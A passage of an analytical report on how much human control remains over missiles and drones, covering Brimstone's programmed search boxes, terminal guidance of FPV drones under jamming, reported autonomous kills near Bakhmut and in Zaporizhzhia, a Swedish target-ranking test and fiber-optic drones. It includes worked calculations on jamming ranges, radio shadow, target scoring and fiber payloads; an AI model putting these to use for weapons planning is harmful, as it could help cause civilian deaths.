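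B-1B bombers and F/A-18E/F fighters already carry LRASM. The Navy finished the first phase of flight tests on the F-35C in April 2026, according to Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Capability and Integration*. A longer-range C-3 version has fallen behind schedule. The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* reported that the Navy planned no integrated or operational tests of the C-3 before fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

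The Navy is also returning to an anti-ship Tomahawk. The Maritime Strike Tomahawk has a radio-frequency seeker, an infrared camera and a two-way data link, which may let a person redirect it in flight. Surface ships received an early operational version between July and September 2025, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Authorizes Buy of 837 Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile Seekers*. The Navy plans to declare initial operational capability in fiscal year 2027 and to decide on full-rate production by 2029.

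The anti-ship Tomahawk has probably been used in combat already. In *Iran conflict 2026*, Sauer and Fabey (2026) examined a U.S. military photograph of the destroyer *Spruance* firing a black Tomahawk during the war with Iran. They judged that this was probably the new missile's first use, partly because President Trump had said U.S. forces had sunk nine Iranian warships. The photograph can't show what the missile hit or whether anyone used the link.

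These sensors should reduce mistakes. In the vehicle example, a seeker with a false identification rate of 0.1% instead of 1% would produce only 0.4 false candidates in the doubled box, fewer than the old seeker produced in the original box. But a staff that had accepted four false candidates before could now accept a box with 4,000 civilian vehicles, 20 times as many as the original held. Civilians gain from the better seeker only if the box grows more slowly than the error rate falls. Improvements in targeting and range tend to come together. DOT&E reported that in fiscal year 2024 the Navy was developing an LRASM upgrade to increase the missile's targeting capabilities and range.

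A missile might correctly identify an enemy destroyer but have no instructions about a ferry beside it, or about survivors the destroyer has stopped to pick up. Engineers could program the missile to break off when another vessel is within a set distance of the target, which would protect the ferry if the sensors detected it. But an enemy captain who learned of the rule could stay close to merchant ships. A person could decide each case while the data link worked, but if the link were jammed, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk would depend, as TASM did, on choices the launching crew had made beforehand.

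## Brimstone: a programmed search area meets new rules of engagement

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile that can search an area chosen by its crew, much as the anti-ship Tomahawk did. It usually arrives in well under a minute, so the crew's information has little time to go out of date. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted it to destroy Soviet armored columns. By the time the missile entered service in 2005, the RAF was fighting insurgents in Iraq, and within a few years the RAF had paid to change how Brimstone finds its target.

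### A missile for armored columns

In the 1980s NATO planners expected to face tens of thousands of Soviet armored vehicles. According to Think Defence, a British defense reference site, RAF analysts concluded that NATO couldn't train new aircrews or take delivery of new aircraft before such a war ended, so the existing crews had to survive and fly again. A missile that found its own targets would let them fire from a distance and turn away. The British government stopped the missile project in 1990, revived it after the Gulf War and chose Brimstone in 1996.

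Harpy can wait for a radar to transmit, but a tank need not transmit anything, so Brimstone carries its own radar. It works at 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3.2 millimeters. A radar beam's width, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. An antenna nearly as wide as the 178-millimeter missile therefore produces a beam of about 1 degree, the figure given in Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*. At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, the same beam would need an antenna more than 5 meters across.

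The seeker sweeps this narrow beam over the ground ahead and to each side, and the missile's computer compares the echoes with a library of targets. Think Defence says the software can tell a tank from a truck, a building or a tree, and can pick the best point on the vehicle to hit.

### One launch, step by step

Before launch, an RAF crew gives the missile the target's position, the distances at which to start and stop searching, a self-destruct distance and an attack mode (Mulholland, 2006, *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*).

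Suppose a Tornado crew receives a report of an enemy column 10 kilometers ahead, with friendly troops holding the ground out to 6 kilometers. The crew programs the missile to start searching at 8 kilometers, stop at 12, and destroy itself at 13. If the missile averages 450 meters per second, it passes over the friendly troops with its seeker idle and begins to search after about 18 seconds. It then has 9 seconds to find a vehicle that matches the library. If it finds none, it destroys itself about 29 seconds after launch. A truck traveling at 40 kilometers per hour covers only about 320 meters in that time.

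| Limit | Who sets it | What it depends on in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Where the search starts and stops | The crew | Navigation |
| Where the missile destroys itself | The crew | Navigation and a working self-destruct device |
| Number of missiles and attack mode | The crew | The seeker's count of valid targets, in column mode |
| Types of vehicle | Whoever compiled the library | The seeker's classification |
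| The individual vehicle | Nobody, if the crew assigns only an area | The seeker's classification |
| Distance from civilians | Nobody, apart from the choice of area | Nothing on board |

Mulholland's briefing listed a data link among future improvements. The early missile had none, so the crew could not call it back. It also could not coordinate with other missiles in flight, so the designers divided up the targets before launch. In column mode, three or six missiles fly down the same corridor, and each attacks a different numbered target according to its release order. In area mode, three to twelve missiles search different patches of ground.

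The column method depends on the seeker counting correctly. If the third vehicle in the column is a bus, the third missile goes on to the fourth vehicle if the seeker rejects the bus, but hits the bus if the seeker misidentifies it as armor.

Mulholland reports that the RAF fired 22 missiles at moving and stationary targets in its 2005 evaluation, and 21 hit. Think Defence reports 30 hits from 31 missiles in trials at China Lake, California, that October, so the two may be counting different firings. Neither reports how often the seeker mistook other vehicles for armor, which matters much more on a road with civilian traffic than on a test range.

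### Why the radar was not enough in Iraq and Afghanistan

Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons* argues that such a missile suited the linear battlefield of the Cold War, because a crew could fire it in the enemy's general direction, in any weather, and rely on it to find and kill tanks. The seeker didn't have to establish whose tank it had found, because any tank beyond a certain line belonged to the Warsaw Pact. A crew that drew the engagement box correctly had already done most of the identification.

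Iraq and Afghanistan had no such line. According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looks much the same to the radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents, and the radar-only missile was unusable because the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact.

Ukrinform's *Britain sends Ukraine advanced laser-guided Brimstone 2 missiles* repeats The Telegraph's claim that the radar mode discounts civilian vehicles. The two claims can be reconciled. If the library contains only tanks, a good seeker should reject both the bus and the pickup. But insurgents drove pickups, and a crew that wanted to attack them would have needed "pickup" in the library. An insurgent's pickup and a farmer's can be the same model, so a better radar would not tell them apart.

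The original missile also had few suitable targets. The RAF wanted a small guided weapon to use against buildings and other unarmored targets, which Brimstone's radar was not made to find. The RAF's Maverick missiles could hit such targets but had a very large warhead. FlightGlobal (2008) quoted the head of the RAF, Glenn Torpy, as saying that a new seeker would give "more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". So concern for civilians was only part of the reason for the change, though it was probably enough to rule out radar-only attacks.

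Britain keeps its detailed rules of engagement secret, but the timing suggests that national rules, rather than NATO's, drove the decision. The British government signed the contract for the new seeker in August 2007, almost two years before NATO's force in Afghanistan tightened its rules for air strikes in July 2009. RAF commanders said that the tighter rules brought NATO into line with procedures the RAF had long followed, according to AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009).

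### Adding the laser

Dual Mode Brimstone entered service in December 2008 with a second seeker that detects laser light. An operator in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile steers toward the reflected spot. The operator can examine the target first and keep watching it during the missile's flight. If a child walks up to a targeted truck, the operator can in principle divert the missile by moving the spot to empty ground.

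The laser also lets the missile hit a mud wall or a parked car that returns a weak radar echo. The *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) from MBDA, the missile's manufacturer, describes three modes. The crew can use the laser alone for stationary targets that reflect little radar energy, both seekers for fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings, or the radar alone to attack several targets at once.

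In the combined mode, the missile switches from laser to radar guidance as it gets close to the target, according to an MBDA sales executive in Defence Procurement International's *FIRE AND BRIMSTONE*. This helps against a speeding motorcycle, because a person may struggle to keep the laser spot on it. It may also mean that moving the spot in the last second or two no longer diverts the missile. A person still chooses the individual vehicle, but has slightly less time to change the decision.

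Laser guidance requires somebody to stay within sight of the target until the missile hits, which is the danger the original design was meant to remove. The RAF could accept this against the Taliban, who had few weapons that could reach a Tornado at medium altitude, whereas a Soviet tank division would have brought its own air defenses. But a Tornado crew with its own laser needed no radio link to the missile or to headquarters, so jamming would not have removed human control. The operator of Protector, the RAF's new armed drone, sits on the ground. The British government said in October 2026 that clearances were in place for Protector to use Brimstone 3. If the drone loses its link during an attack, the operator can no longer see the target or move the laser.

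### Results in combat

The RAF first fired the dual-mode missile in Afghanistan in 2009, in June according to CSIS and late in the year according to FlightGlobal. Its best-known results come from the 2011 war in Libya, where British crews used both kinds of guidance.

On July 2, a Libyan government T-55 tank was hiding from air attack in an alley in the Djebel Nafusa region. Think Defence says one dual-mode missile destroyed it without damaging the surrounding buildings. The small warhead, with a main charge of 6.2 kilograms, was a large part of the reason. A radar-guided missile with the same warhead might also have spared the buildings, but only a person could look into the alley and decide whether to attack there.

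In September the RAF used radar guidance in combat for the first time. NATO had found a large group of armored vehicles near Sebha, about 640 kilometers south of Tripoli, and two Tornados fired 22 missiles at them, including 12 in a single salvo from one aircraft. Major General Nick Pope, a military spokesman quoted in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), said observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire and that the missiles had most likely destroyed or badly damaged others. This was an early estimate. CSIS also lists seven or eight vehicles destroyed, with no reported harm to civilians.

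The Sebha attack was close to what the designers had in mind. People found the group and confirmed that it was military, and the missiles' computers divided the vehicles among the missiles. The attack could count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's later definitions, since the vehicles were a specific group. But Pope also said the aircraft had gone to Sebha because government troops were reportedly shelling civilians there, so the area was not remote from people. He did not say how far the vehicles were from the nearest houses.

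Several accounts credit Brimstone with a success rate of 98 percent in Libya. Defense Media Network puts the number fired at over 120, which would mean only two or three failures. At that rate, nearly all of the Sebha missiles that left no visible fire must have hit something, unless the figure leaves them out. CSIS quotes Stephen Dalton, then head of the RAF, telling members of Parliament that the missile "did exactly what we expected". That is evidence that the missile worked, but not that each target was the right one. Most of the firings were also single laser-guided shots, so the 98 percent figure is weak evidence about the radar's ability to choose targets.

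The RAF used another 230 Brimstones in Iraq and Syria between November 2014 and September 2016, according to a parliamentary answer that Think Defence reproduces. The answer gives their cost but not their results. The Ministry of Defence's *Preventing civilian casualties and coordinating strike action* (2015) said planners considered the risk to civilians when choosing a weapon for each mission.

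### Ukraine from 2022

In April 2022 Britain promised Ukraine "hundreds" of Brimstones, according to The War Zone's *Brimstone Precision-Guided Missiles Are Headed To Ukraine Within Weeks*. Ukraine had no aircraft equipped to fire them, so its soldiers launched them from rails on converted commercial trucks. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian SOF demonstrated the launches of Brimstone missiles* puts the total supplied at about 600. It lists the range from a ground launch as up to 10 kilometers for the first version and up to 16 for Brimstone 2.

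Wreckage shows that Ukraine first used the Brimstone 1. The Armourer's Bench, a weapons history site, describes photographs from May 6, 2022 of the missile's tail, including a part made in September 2001. This version has no laser seeker, so nobody could have guided it after launch. Photographs of an apparently intact missile appeared two days later. If Ukrainian troops had already fired it, its self-destruct device had failed, but the photographer may have found it before launch.

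We can't tell from the missile's version what the crew knew at launch. Even a radar-only Brimstone has both a direct mode, in which a person picks the target before firing, and an indirect mode, in which the missile searches an assigned area. A May 17, 2022 post in UK Defence Journal's *British Brimstone missiles filmed destroying Russian tanks* describes footage of two vehicles hit in very quick succession. Someone was filming the vehicles when the missiles arrived, which suggests that Ukrainian forces had already found them.

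In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, airpower researcher Justin Bronk called Brimstone 1 the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war so far. He said it could find and kill tanks in an assigned "target grid". That fairly describes the indirect mode but doesn't establish that Ukrainian crews used that mode. He also said the missiles communicate with one another to avoid hitting the same target. This is hard to reconcile with the missile's lack of a data link in 2006, and it is more likely that targets were divided among the missiles before launch.

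It is even less clear how Brimstone 2 missiles were guided in Ukraine, because they can select from a stored list or follow a laser. Britain had confirmed sending them by November 2022. Forces News' *Brimstone 2* quotes the Ministry of Defence saying that Ukrainian forces were using the missile successfully against armored vehicles. Ukraine's special operations forces later reported destroying an infantry fighting vehicle and a field ammunition depot, according to SOFX's *Brimstone missiles used by Ukrainian Special Operations Forces to destroy Russian military*. The depot is more likely to have been hit with laser guidance than with a radar search for armor, but the report doesn't specify the mode.

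### The same box in two places

Suppose a crew programs the 4-kilometer search strip from the earlier example twice, with the same library of armored vehicles. The first strip lies across open desert where reconnaissance has found eight tanks and no civilians. Almost any mistake there wastes a missile or hits a second military vehicle. The second strip crosses a town with one tank in it. The seeker has to reject hundreds of civilian vehicles, and even if it rejects them all, it might attack the tank while a family is sheltering behind it. A commander could reasonably approve the first attack and refuse the second, though the missile's settings are the same.

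A commander who based approval only on the size of the box and the target class would miss this difference. The commander also has to know who is inside the box, and the missile can't supply that information. In the desert, a drone or a patrol might provide it shortly before launch, and it would probably stay true for the 29 seconds of flight.

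## Drones that attack without an operator: Ukraine and a Swedish test

A Brimstone crew's information has to stay accurate for about half a minute. A small attack drone may fly for 15 minutes before it reaches a target, but its operator can normally see the target through the drone's camera until impact. Russia and Ukraine build millions of these drones a year. Many are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers over a radio link. The link often fails in the last few hundred meters, so engineers have added software that finishes the attack without the pilot. In a few cases since 2024, the software has reportedly chosen the target as well.

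### Why the link fails near the target

An operator can control a drone by radio only while the drone can distinguish the operator's signal from enemy jamming. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If an operator and a jammer transmit at equal power, from distances *d*ₒ and *d*ⱼ, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger by a factor of (*d*ₒ/*d*ⱼ)². Suppose the operator is 10 kilometers from an enemy truck carrying a jammer. Halfway there, the two signals are equally strong. One kilometer from the truck, the jammer's signal is 81 times stronger, and at 200 meters it is about 2,400 times stronger. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency let the drone get closer before it loses contact, but the jammer's advantage still grows as the drone approaches.

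Trees and hills also cut radio links. Suppose the operator's antenna is 4 meters high, the truck is 8 kilometers away, and a row of 15-meter trees stands 200 meters in front of the truck. A straight line from the antenna over the treetops passes about 15 meters above the truck, so a drone that descends below that height is in the trees' radio shadow. If the drone loses 1 meter of height for every 10 meters it flies forward, it enters the shadow about 150 meters from the truck. At 20 meters per second, the pilot may have no picture for the last seven or eight seconds. A truck traveling at 40 kilometers per hour covers more than 80 meters in that time. Radio waves bend a little around obstacles, so the picture sometimes breaks up instead of vanishing. Pilots who fly the whole route low to avoid air defenses lose the picture sooner.

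Climbing back up or moving the operator closer would help with the trees, but both are dangerous. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who describes a "kill zone" about 25 kilometers deep on each side of the front, where drones make movement close to suicidal. Other estimates put the depth at 15 to 20 kilometers. Some drones trail a fiber-optic cable instead of using radio.

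### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, the operator finds a target and locks the software onto it. The software stores the patch of the image that shows the target, finds the closest match in the next frame, and steers the drone toward it. At 30 frames per second and 20 meters per second, the drone moves only about 67 centimeters between frames, so the target's image changes very little. If the operator locks on at 400 meters, the drone then flies for about 20 seconds without needing any signal.

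A basic tracker of this kind follows a pattern of pixels and can't tell a truck from a tank. It can switch to something else if smoke or another vehicle crosses the view. The operator identifies the target and can usually break off the attack while the link works. Once jamming cuts the link, the operator's part has ended at lock-on, as the Lieber Institute notes. If a child walks up to the targeted truck 10 seconds later, the operator can't steer the drone away, whereas a Brimstone crew might divert its missile by moving the laser spot.

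Both armies widely use machine vision to guide drones through the final seconds of an attack. In January, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) described drones on both sides that sometimes completed those seconds alone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reported that in August 2026 machine vision was still in large-scale use only for this last stage, after an operator had picked the target.

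One person can also assign targets to several drones. In a live-fire test in Florida that the drone software company Auterion (2026) announced in January, one operator assigned three drones to three separate targets and authorized the use of force, and the software handled the final approach. But operators in Ukraine report that attacks already come faster than they can properly review. The Lieber Institute argues that a person who approves machine-generated targets in seconds isn't exercising judgment at all. That criticism applies much more to a tired operator clicking through suggested targets than to a pilot who has searched for and found a truck, then watched it for a minute.

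### How much does it improve the hit rate?

Public figures on drone success rates are rough. RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the pilot. In March 2025, CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. On average, a unit uses five drones per hit at a 20 percent success rate and 1.25 at 80 percent.

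A gain this large deserves some suspicion, because the CSIS figures don't come from a controlled trial and hit rates depend heavily on which missions are counted. Jakub Jajcay, a foreign volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2025 that his unit hit the intended target in 43 percent of its sorties. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the unit had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. If one source counts declined missions and another doesn't, the difference could look like an effect of software.

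It is still believable that drones able to finish an attack without a signal hit more often, since they should survive jamming that defeats ordinary ones. Smoke, bad light, a dead battery or a faulty fuse will stop either kind. A hit rate also measures only whether the drone struck what the operator had selected, so a strike on an ambulance would count as a hit if the operator had selected it.

### Operation Spiderweb

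On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers at several airbases with 117 small drones. Trucks had carried the drones, hidden in wooden cabins with remote-controlled roofs, close to the bases. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The operators worked through Russian mobile phone networks, so a weak or delayed signal could disrupt their control as much as jamming could.

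The SBU said it had combined manual control with software. When some of the drones lost their signal, they continued along a preplanned route, and the charge went off after the drone reached its assigned aircraft. These drones continued the attack after losing their link, as the radar munition in the hypothetical order was meant to do. Ukrainian reports said the SBU had trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a museum, partly so that the drones would hit weak points such as fuel tanks.

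According to this account, people chose the airbases, the types of aircraft and the individual targets. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own operator. The SBU gave no time limit, and a small drone's battery would have run out within minutes anyway.

Most of this account comes from the SBU itself, including the videos it released. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while U.S. officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and around 10 of those destroyed. It is unknown how many drones finished their attacks without a signal, or whether any of those drones hit a bomber. It is also unclear whether the software would have crashed a drone into an empty parking space or sent it to attack the next bomber. At an airbase the difference hardly matters to civilians, because parked bombers are huge, few bystanders are near them, and the next bomber is also a military target.

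### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described an attack with much looser limits. He told New Scientist that ten quadcopters set to "Terminator Mode" had flown to the front in 2024. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him saying that the drones had no connection, sent back no video, and would kill everything they found in the chosen area.

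Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) reports that the drones killed at least two soldiers, and Toggweiler's *Ukraine* adds that they destroyed a truck. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test.

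People chose the area, launched the drones and turned on the attack mode. According to Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the drones first flew toward the battlefield and then switched to searching a defined area. After the switch, nobody could approve or stop an attack. The permission to attack lasted until the batteries ran out, unless the software had a timer that ended it sooner.

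Like the radar munition's box, this boundary would work without a link but would depend on navigation. The Lieber Institute notes that navigation drifts when the drone has no satellite signal. If a drone's position error grows by 2 percent of the distance it flies, a made-up but reasonable figure, it could be 200 meters off after 10 kilometers. The staff would have to draw the boundary at least 200 meters inside the area they considered safe to attack.

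The target class is less clear. "Everything" can't be literally true, because recognition software finds only the kinds of object it has been trained to find, presumably people and vehicles here. But nothing in Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the drones could distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or from a farmer. If they couldn't, distinction depended entirely on the choice of area. That might be adequate for a field between two armies, but not for Chasiv Yar itself, where several hundred civilians were still living that spring. Even in the field, the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a drone that attacks everyone it detects will attack them too.

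The evidence is mainly the word of one man, who sells drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) described him as having "confirmed" the killings, but a maker can't confirm his own claim. Since the ten drones sent no video, someone must have learned of the deaths in another way, perhaps from a separate reconnaissance drone. His story is still plausible, because the necessary software existed in 2024 and the admission invites criticism even if it also attracts customers.

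Several news outlets called these the first killings by fully autonomous drones. Whether they were the first depends on what counts as fully autonomous. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions in Libya had been able to attack without a data connection, though it did not establish that they had killed anyone. Harpy could have killed a radar crew decades ago, but its target would have been the radar. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the software used near Bakhmut apparently treated people themselves as targets, which was new.

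### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published its investigation of the attack on August 24. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

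The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that looks like a large toy airplane. According to the investigators, Russian operators programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. It could navigate there without satellites by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, the software was supposed to find a propane tank and steer the drone into it. Instead, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and blew up.

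The people who set the limits therefore chose a very small area and a narrow target class, and they had no role after launch. Nobody has reported a time limit, but the drone could not wait and search for hours as Harpy can.

Meduza lists the evidence that nobody was flying the drone. It was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The missing antennas are stronger evidence than the radio silence, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting. Neither shows that software chose the target, since a drone could also fly to fixed coordinates without contact with an operator. For evidence that software did choose it, the investigators relied on an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said it held code listing the kinds of object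 the software had learned to attack.

Nvidia confirmed that photographs from the newspaper showed its product, said it did not sell the part in Russia, and acknowledged that resellers offer it widely. But the photographs were of two other drones that had not fully exploded. The article did not show wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicizing Russian crimes, for what was inside it. Their account doesn't depend on a single crash, however, because Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July 6 and says Russia has been testing such drones in the city since May.

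It is also uncertain whether the software had identified a tank before the crash. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says the drone hit a wall on its way to the tanks. If so, the immediate cause was poor obstacle avoidance, and the software may never have mistaken anything for a propane tank.

Better software would not have made the attack safe, because a direct hit on the tanks could have started a fire or an explosion that killed more people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." They also selected a gas station in a large city, where anyone would expect customers and staff. A gas station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, and no report suggests that this one did. Before launch, people made the decision that put civilians in danger. Whether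 a court could hold them responsible for an attack that nobody watched is a separate question.

Former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukraine is running its own tests of target-selecting software in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths from attacks in these tests had been reported by late August.

### The test at Karlskoga

A test in Sweden in January 2026 shows more clearly how such software chooses. Researchers from Uppsala University founded the company behind it, Scaleout Systems, in 2018 to bring machine learning to civilian trucks. The company later turned to military work and joined a project led by the weapons manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors to build a cheap attack drone called ALMA, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026).

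InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that a Swedish drone detected several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and attacked it. People had defined the mission and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene, and the connection worked throughout. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map people had drawn. In the Pentagon's terms, this was an operator-supervised weapon, with a human on the loop.

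Scaleout describes the software in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). A Jetson Orin Nano, from the same family of computers as the one in the Russian drones, detects known types of vehicle in each frame and uses their apparent size to estimate their distance. For a camera with focal length *f*, measured in pixels, an object of real width *W* that appears *w* pixels wide is at distance *fW*/*w*. With *f* = 1,000, a vehicle 6 meters long that spans 30 pixels is 200 meters away. If the software measures 31 pixels, the estimate is about 194 meters. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 percent for single frames, and of 1 or 2 meters when the software averaged many frames.

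The formula also depends on the software classifying the object correctly. If it labels a 12-meter truck as a 6-meter vehicle, the truck is twice as far away as the drone calculates.

The software chooses among the vehicles by scoring each one on its type, how often the drone has seen it and how confident the recognition is. Scaleout has not published the formula, but a simple version would multiply the target's value by the confidence. Suppose a missile launcher is worth 10 and a radar vehicle 6. A radar vehicle recognized with 90 percent confidence scores 5.4. A logging truck misidentified as a launcher with 60 percent confidence scores 6, so the drone attacks the truck. Raising the value of launchers makes this mistake more likely. A commander would also want a minimum confidence, such as 85 percent, below which no vehicle could be a target, whatever its value.

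The ranking also keeps changing during the flight. If something with a higher score comes into view, the drone can turn toward it without an operator's approval. A commander who approves the mission therefore approves in advance every target that might come to rank highest.

Updates could also change the target class. Scaleout says it can send new recognition models to whole swarms without manual intervention, and its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, told reporters that a model could be updated within a day. Such updates would help drones deal with new camouflage, but a commander who signs the same order two days in a row might release drones that recognize different things each day.

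Scaleout says the test used an Airolit S1 and lists the targets as a launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, but InternetUA reports that an ALMA attacked an engineering vehicle. The engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of those targets, or the two accounts may describe different flights. BAE didn't mention a strike in its press release on the three-day event. Scaleout doesn't say how many times it ran the test or how often the software picked the wrong object, and it gives no time limit for the mission.

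Scaleout says the drone works without a network connection, but a pilot was on standby over a working link. Most likely the link was there for safety and the software didn't use it. If so, the test was good evidence that a small computer can do the whole job, but weak evidence about how the drone would perform under jamming. Scaleout lists GPS drift among the sources of error, so the drone was apparently receiving satellite navigation signals, which an enemy would try to block.

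### One target or a whole class

| Case | Area | Permitted targets | Who picked the individual target | Person's role after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terminal guidance | Wherever the operator flies | One object | The operator | Flies the drone until lock-on |
| Spiderweb | Several airbases | Assigned aircraft | People, by the SBU's account | Flies the drone while the signal lasts |
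| Bakhmut | A chosen area at the front | Anything the software detects | The software | Turns on the attack mode |
| Zaporizhzhia | One gas station | Propane tanks, reportedly | The software, if it got that far | None |
| Karlskoga | A mapped part of a test range | Listed types of vehicle | The software | Watches and can intervene |

The people who launched the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia drones had made very different decisions, although news reports called both "fully autonomous". The Russian operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone knew which site they were attacking. If the propane tanks at one station count as a specific group of targets, that drone could be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, like the Brimstones at Sebha. The drones near Bakhmut could not be, because nobody had selected a particular soldier or unit. Yet the Zaporizhzhia attack was the one that killed civilians,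 and how precisely a person chooses a target is little indication of whether the target is lawful.

When a person picks a specific target, someone has at least looked at it and decided that it is an enemy truck, but nobody has done this when software picks a target within a class. Terminal guidance can shift from the first case to the second during a single attack. Suppose an operator locks onto a truck, jamming cuts the link, and the truck goes behind a barn. A basic tracker would then lose its target, but a drone with recognition software, like the one in Sweden, would fly to the truck's last known position and look for it again. If a different truck comes out from behind the barn, the drone may well attack that one, even though the operator approved an attack only on the first.

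Engineers can narrow this gap with limits like those in the radar order, on a much smaller scale. A truck traveling at 40 kilometers per hour covers about 56 meters in five seconds. The software could accept only a truck within 56 meters of the last sighting, and abort the attack if it finds none within five seconds. These limits are an engagement box, a target class restriction and a time window that apply from the moment the drone loses sight of the target. The drone would miss some valid targets, since the right truck might stay behind the barn for six seconds, and the limits would still fail if the wrong truck were parked there all along.

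## Fiber-optic drones and airborne relays

An armed force can try to keep a drone's operator connected instead of authorizing the drone to finish an attack alone. Russia and Ukraine both do this by putting a reel of optical fiber on the drone, so that commands and video travel through the fiber instead of by radio. For targets beyond the cable's reach, they relay radio signals through other aircraft or satellites. If the link holds until impact, a person can approve each target separately and change the decision in the last seconds.

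### How the cable works

A fiber-optic FPV drone is much like a radio-controlled one. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), manufacturers leave out the radio and antennas and install a spool of optical fiber and a media converter, which turns electrical signals into light and back. The drone carries the spool, so the fiber unwinds behind it and settles on the ground. If the spool stayed with the operator, the drone would have to drag kilometers of fiber through trees and fences.

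Radio jamming can't break a fiber-optic drone's control link, because the drone has no control antenna to jam and radio waves don't disturb the infrared light in the fiber. The fiber also bends around obstacles, so the operator still gets video when the drone drops behind a row of trees.

Light in good optical fiber weakens by about 0.2 decibels per kilometer at the fiber's most transparent wavelength, so a tenth of it remains after 50 kilometers and a hundredth after 100. Sharp bends let more light escape. One spool maker told Ukrainska Pravda that a kink or uneven winding ruins the reel.

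The cable also lets a drone wait for a target. Russian crews often use the Knyaz Vandal, which has a range of up to 40 kilometers, as a "sitter" for ambushes. The drone can sit on the ground near a road while the operator watches through its camera and decides which vehicle to attack. Harpy also waits for a target, but its computer selects what to attack.

A drone with 20 kilometers of fiber can't attack anything 30 kilometers away while it stays connected. This limit works even when satellite navigation fails, unlike an engagement box stored in software, but it restricts only distance.

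### Weight, range and price

Coated fiber of the usual thickness weighs roughly 50 to 70 grams per kilometer, so 20 kilometers weighs 1 to 1.4 kilograms and 50 kilometers weighs 2.5 to 3.5 kilograms. If a drone can lift 4 kilograms, carrying 50 kilometers of fiber leaves 0.5 to 1.5 kilograms for the warhead and reel. The weight also makes the drone slower and less agile, and a sharp turn can snag the fiber.

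Most Ukrainian units fly fiber-optic drones 15 to 25 kilometers. Ihor Raikov, who heads unmanned systems in the National Guard's Khartiia brigade, said his unit had extended its range from 10 to 25 kilometers and was working on distances of up to 50. Ptashka Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, released footage in December 2025 of what it said were 50-kilometer strikes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable*. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company sells 100-kilometer reels in Russia for about $4,515. A reel that long would hold 5 to 7 kilograms of fiber and need a larger aircraft.

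Fiber became much more expensive in early 2026. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that the price rose from $4–5 per kilometer to $20, and sometimes $30. Ukrainian soldier Dimko Zhluktenko, quoted by 404 Media (2026), said a 50-kilometer spool had risen from $300 to about $2,500. An ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent.

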